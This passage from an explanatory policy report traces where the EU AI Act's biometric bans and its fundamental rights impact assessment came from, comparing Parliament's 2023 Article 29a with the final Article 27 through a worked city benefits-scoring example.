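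The talks considerably changed the rules on later identification. If police run a facial search after the person has probably left the scene, the search falls outside the ban, according to the law firm Freshfields. Critics objected that police and migration officers may still use emotion recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?*. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret them, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

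### Where the bans more likely came from

Data protection authorities asked for much of what Parliament adopted. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal. They called for a ban on automated recognition of human features in public spaces, by anyone and for any purpose. They also wanted to ban biometric categorisation by traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, and emotion recognition with a few exceptions, for example in health care. Their advice came before the second study and was much closer to the 2023 text. Even González Fuster cited the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, when she noted broad agreement in 2020 on the need for "clear red lines".

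Campaigners pressed for the same bans in public. ECNL's *Civic voices heard* (2021) says that more than 40 civil society organisations lobbied Parliament over the 2021 resolution, and calls the result a victory. ECNL was one of those organisations and had reason to claim credit. But campaigners also made specific demands that were not in the department's studies. In *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed that Article 5 should cover retrospective identification, private operators, categorisation and emotion recognition. Parliament included all of these in some form. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic account of Article 5, also credits both the data protection bodies and groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights during the legislative process.

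Two other studies make it harder to tell how much the department contributed. One is a study on biometrics that González Fuster wrote with Michalina Nadolna Peeters for STOA after the Commission published its proposal. According to Digital Policy Alert, they examined remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, and identified gaps in the draft law. If González Fuster's arguments persuaded members in 2022 or 2023, it may have been through this study, which addressed the bill directly.

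The Greens/EFA group published its own study, *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states*, on 25 October 2021. The study came out 19 days after the policing resolution, so it cannot have shaped that text, but it gave supporters of a ban new material for the AI Act. The group used an interactive map to show where authorities were already testing or using the technology. Its members had voted for restrictions before the study appeared, so it probably helped them argue for a position they already held.

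The clearest sign that Parliament used the department's work is its definition of "biometric-based data". Under the GDPR, data count as "biometric" only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A rule on emotion recognition that depends on biometric data could therefore miss a camera that registers a frown, because the camera may not identify anyone. Wendehorst and Duller proposed a wider category, "biometrics-based data", to close this gap, as Digital Watch's *European Parliament publishes study on biometric profiling* describes. Parliament added "biometric-based data" to its 2023 position, a term missing from the Commission's proposal, according to IAPP's *Biometrics under the EU AI Act*.

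The term is unusual, the study came first, and the new definition served the same purpose in both texts. JURI had requested the study and also gave an opinion on the AI Act, so it could plausibly have brought the idea into the negotiations. Another adviser could also have passed it on. The definition was dropped during talks with the Council. The final Act's definition of emotion recognition refers only to "biometric data", as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

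Wendehorst and Duller also proposed that the Commission be able to update the list of prohibited practices periodically. The final Act partly reflects this proposal. Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list, in Article 5, needs amending, but the Commission cannot change it by itself. The Commission had already proposed a yearly review of the high-risk list, so negotiators could have extended that clause to the prohibitions without drawing on the study.

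## Where did the fundamental rights impact assessment come from?

Under Parliament's 2023 position on the AI Act, organisations such as cities, banks and employers would have to write down how a high-risk AI system might affect people's rights, and what they would do about the risks, before they started using it. Parliament called this new requirement a fundamental rights impact assessment and put it in a new Article 29a. It had demanded a similar assessment in its 2021 resolution on policing, and several political groups took up the idea in 2022. The Policy Department's studies played little visible part in developing the requirement.

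### The gap in the Commission's proposal

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the organisation that uses it. The Commission called that organisation the "user". Parliament changed the word to "deployer", meaning anyone who uses a system under their own authority. Voss had used "deployer" in a slightly different sense in his 2020 liability draft.

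Most of the duties fell on providers, as the data rights consultancy AWO (2023) and the European Institute of Public Administration (*Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI*) both noted. Providers of high-risk systems had to identify and reduce risks, including those to fundamental rights, and check that the system complied with the Act before selling it. Users had to follow the provider's instructions, supply relevant data, watch for problems and keep the system's logs.

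Under the GDPR, users already had to carry out a data protection impact assessment when they processed personal data in a way that was likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Commission told them to draw on the provider's information for this assessment, but gave them no general duty to consider how their own use of a system would affect people. A provider can test a system on national data and find it accurate without knowing which neighbourhoods a city will apply it to, or whether officials will stop someone's payments as soon as they see a bad score.

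### From the ethics resolution to the 2022 amendments

In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), JURI argued that ethical guidance "cannot ensure that developers, deployers and users act fairly". The draft law annexed to Parliament's ethics resolution that year would have had national authorities, rather than the organisations using the technology, carry out both the risk assessments and the compliance assessments. The scheme was therefore closer to the checks that providers later faced than to Article 29a.

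Neither of the department's two studies on policing and biometrics had a fundamental rights impact assessment among its main recommendations. González Fuster wanted an assessment of gaps in existing law, and Pingen's summary of Wendehorst and Duller's advice mentions no assessment duty for users.

In its October 2021 resolution on policing, Parliament called for a "compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment" before police or courts deployed any AI system. It also wanted civil society to take part and authorities to publish the results as far as possible. The demand covered fewer organisations than Article 29a later did, but it applied to all their AI systems, not only high-risk ones.

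The idea took longer to reach the AI Act. Benifei and Tudorache, the two co-rapporteurs, presented their draft report in April 2022. Their explanation, published by the European Parliament (2022), described users' role mainly as appointing competent people to oversee a system and reporting incidents. Members had tabled some 3,000 amendments by 30 June. In a debate that day, the Socialist group and several others wanted users to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Benifei called this "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal". The committees voted almost a year later.

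### JURI asked for less

JURI, which had ordered several of the department's studies, gave an opinion on the Act, again with Voss as rapporteur. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) reported that JURI had exclusive competence over some parts of the text. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists these parts as the information that providers give users (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), transparency rules for certain systems (Article 52 of the proposal) and codes of conduct (Article 69). The list does not include the duties of users in Article 29, so JURI could propose changes to them, but IMCO and LIBE were free to ignore its proposals.

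JURI adopted the opinion on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to 1, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) does not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. The closest provision is a sentence in Amendment 80 that would require users who control a high-risk system to carry out a risk assessment "limited to the potential adverse effects" of using it, along with measures to reduce those effects. Users would not have to consult anyone, publish anything or abandon a system they could not make safe, and they could reuse their data protection assessments.

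Some of JURI's other wording for Article 29 reappears in Parliament's 2023 position. For example, both texts require users' data to be "sufficiently representative" and let users "revert" to data protection assessments. But Parliament's position omits JURI's sentence on risk assessment, and its Article 29a requires much more than that sentence did. If the department had persuaded JURI that users should assess fundamental rights, JURI would probably have proposed this in its opinion.

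JURI's opinion proposed several new definitions for the Act, but none for "biometrics-based data". If the term in Parliament's position came from Wendehorst and Duller's study, it probably didn't come through JURI.

### How Article 29a would have worked

Under the position that the European Parliament (2024) published in the Official Journal, almost any deployer, public or private, of a system in Annex III would have had to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it. Annex III is the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. Parliament exempted only systems for critical infrastructure. A city, for example, would have had to complete an assessment before using a system that ranks benefit claims by how likely each claimant is to be ineligible, so that officials can check the most doubtful claims first.

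The city would describe the system's purpose, where and for how long it would run, and which groups it was likely to affect. It would check that its plans complied with fundamental rights law. It would set out the foreseeable effects on people's rights, the specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable people, and any harm to the environment. The assessment would end with a detailed plan for reducing the harms and with arrangements for human oversight, complaints and redress.

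Suppose the city tries the system on 10,000 past claims, of which 2,000 came from people in temporary housing. The system flags 500 claims as doubtful, 300 of them from this group. That is 15% of the claims from people in temporary housing but only 2.5% of the rest, perhaps because frequent changes of address make the system more likely to flag a claim. The provider could easily have missed this if few people in its own test data lived in temporary housing.

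The city would notify the national supervisory authority and relevant stakeholders. As far as possible, it would also involve representatives of the people affected, including equality bodies, consumer and data protection agencies, and employers' and workers' organisations. It would have to give them six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized businesses could skip this step. A housing charity, for example, might explain that the city moves families between hostels, so their changes of address are not a sign of fraud. The city would not have to follow that advice.

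The city might then remove address history from the data and require an official to review every flagged claim before stopping a payment. If it could not find a detailed plan for reducing the risks, it would not be allowed to start using the system and would have to tell the supplier and the supervisory authority promptly. This requirement was the strictest part of the article, but it depended heavily on the city's honesty because nobody had to approve the plan in advance.

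As a public authority, the city would also publish a summary of its assessment. It could draw on earlier assessments for similar systems, but would need a new one if circumstances changed. If it also had to do a data protection assessment, it would do the two together and publish the data protection assessment as an addendum.

### Likelier sources

The assessment's basic form came from data protection law. Since 2018 the GDPR has required organisations to describe risky processing in advance, assess the risks to people and plan safeguards. If a high risk remains, they must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. Parliament extended this approach to harms that do not come from handling personal data, and linked the two assessments in Article 29a.

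The idea of assessing fundamental rights also predates both department studies. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero published a model for assessing the human rights, social and ethical effects of AI in 2018. In its April 2019 guidelines, the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI recommended a "fundamental rights impact assessment" for systems that might harm those rights. JURI cited the guidelines in its ethics report.

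A month later the Commissioner for Human Rights of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommended that governments require public authorities to assess AI systems they buy or use. The Commissioner also recommended that an authority not use a system if it could not meaningfully reduce the risks it found. This second recommendation is very close to the rule in Article 29a, and is less common than a general call for assessment.

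In November 2021 more than 100 civil society organisations, including EDRi and ECNL, called for the AI Act to require users to assess every high-risk system before deploying it. They wanted users to identify the groups affected and consider the environment as well as fundamental rights. All of this appears in Article 29a, and the request came seven months before the committee debate. The environmental requirement is the most distinctive match, but it is not conclusive evidence of influence, since members were adding the environment to many other parts of the Act. After the June 2023 vote, ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023) welcomed the duty on "companies and public institutions".

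The 2021 resolution, JURI's opinion and Article 29a do not name a department study as the source of the duty. In 2023 Parliament added two citations to the Act's opening lines, for the opinions of the European Central Bank and the data protection bodies. Those lines record formal consultations, so the absence of a study from them is only weak evidence against the department's influence. Stronger evidence is that the expert group, the Council of Europe and the campaigners had all asked for something close to Article 29a, while the department's main recommendations did not include anything similar. A member may still have used González Fuster's account of gaps in police data protection to argue for the assessment.

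### What the final Act kept

In the talks with the Council, negotiators kept the assessment as Article 27 but removed many of its stricter requirements.

| Question | Article 29a, June 2023 | Article 27 of the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess? | Deployers of almost all Annex III systems | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance |
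| Must they describe the use, affected groups and specific risks? | Yes | Yes |
| Must they check compliance with fundamental rights law? | Yes | Not as part of the assessment |
| Must they assess environmental harm? | Yes | No |
| What must they plan? | How to reduce the harms identified | What to do if the risks materialise, including complaints and governance |
| Must they involve affected groups? | As far as possible, except small and medium-sized businesses | No, though a recital encourages it |
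| What do they tell the authority? | That an assessment is under way, and if they cannot reduce the risks | The results |
| What if they cannot reduce the risks? | They may not use the system | No specific rule |

Parliament's 2023 text would have covered an ordinary private employer using AI to sort job applications, but Article 27 does not. The city is still covered and would have to record the risk to people in temporary housing. Once it had reported its results, however, Article 27 would not require it to correct the imbalance before using the system, though laws against discrimination would still apply.

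### Cost, duplication and delay

Voss's opinion aimed to avoid duplication, and that concern has some merit here. Our city would almost certainly have to do a data protection assessment already, because it would be scoring people from their personal records. The GDPR refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, so a thorough assessment should cover discrimination too. A second assessment takes staff time, and a small authority may complete it without learning anything new.

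Supporters can reply that data protection assessments start from how an organisation handles data. The city could show that it stores housing records securely and has a legal basis for using them, and still never ask why one group receives so many checks or how a claimant can challenge a score. Article 27 explicitly requires it to consider affected groups, oversight and complaints. The objection is therefore a better argument against writing two separate documents than against the duty itself.

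EU lawmakers accepted much of that distinction in 2026, when they amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament adopted on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The final text lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it, and requires the Commission's AI Office to provide a questionnaire to simplify the task (Council of the EU, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's wider burdens, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time.

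The Omnibus postponed Article 27 and the other main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the harmonised standards was ready.

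If our city starts using a newly marketed system in January 2028, it must complete the assessment first. If it was already using the system before 2 December 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant change to the design makes the duty apply sooner.
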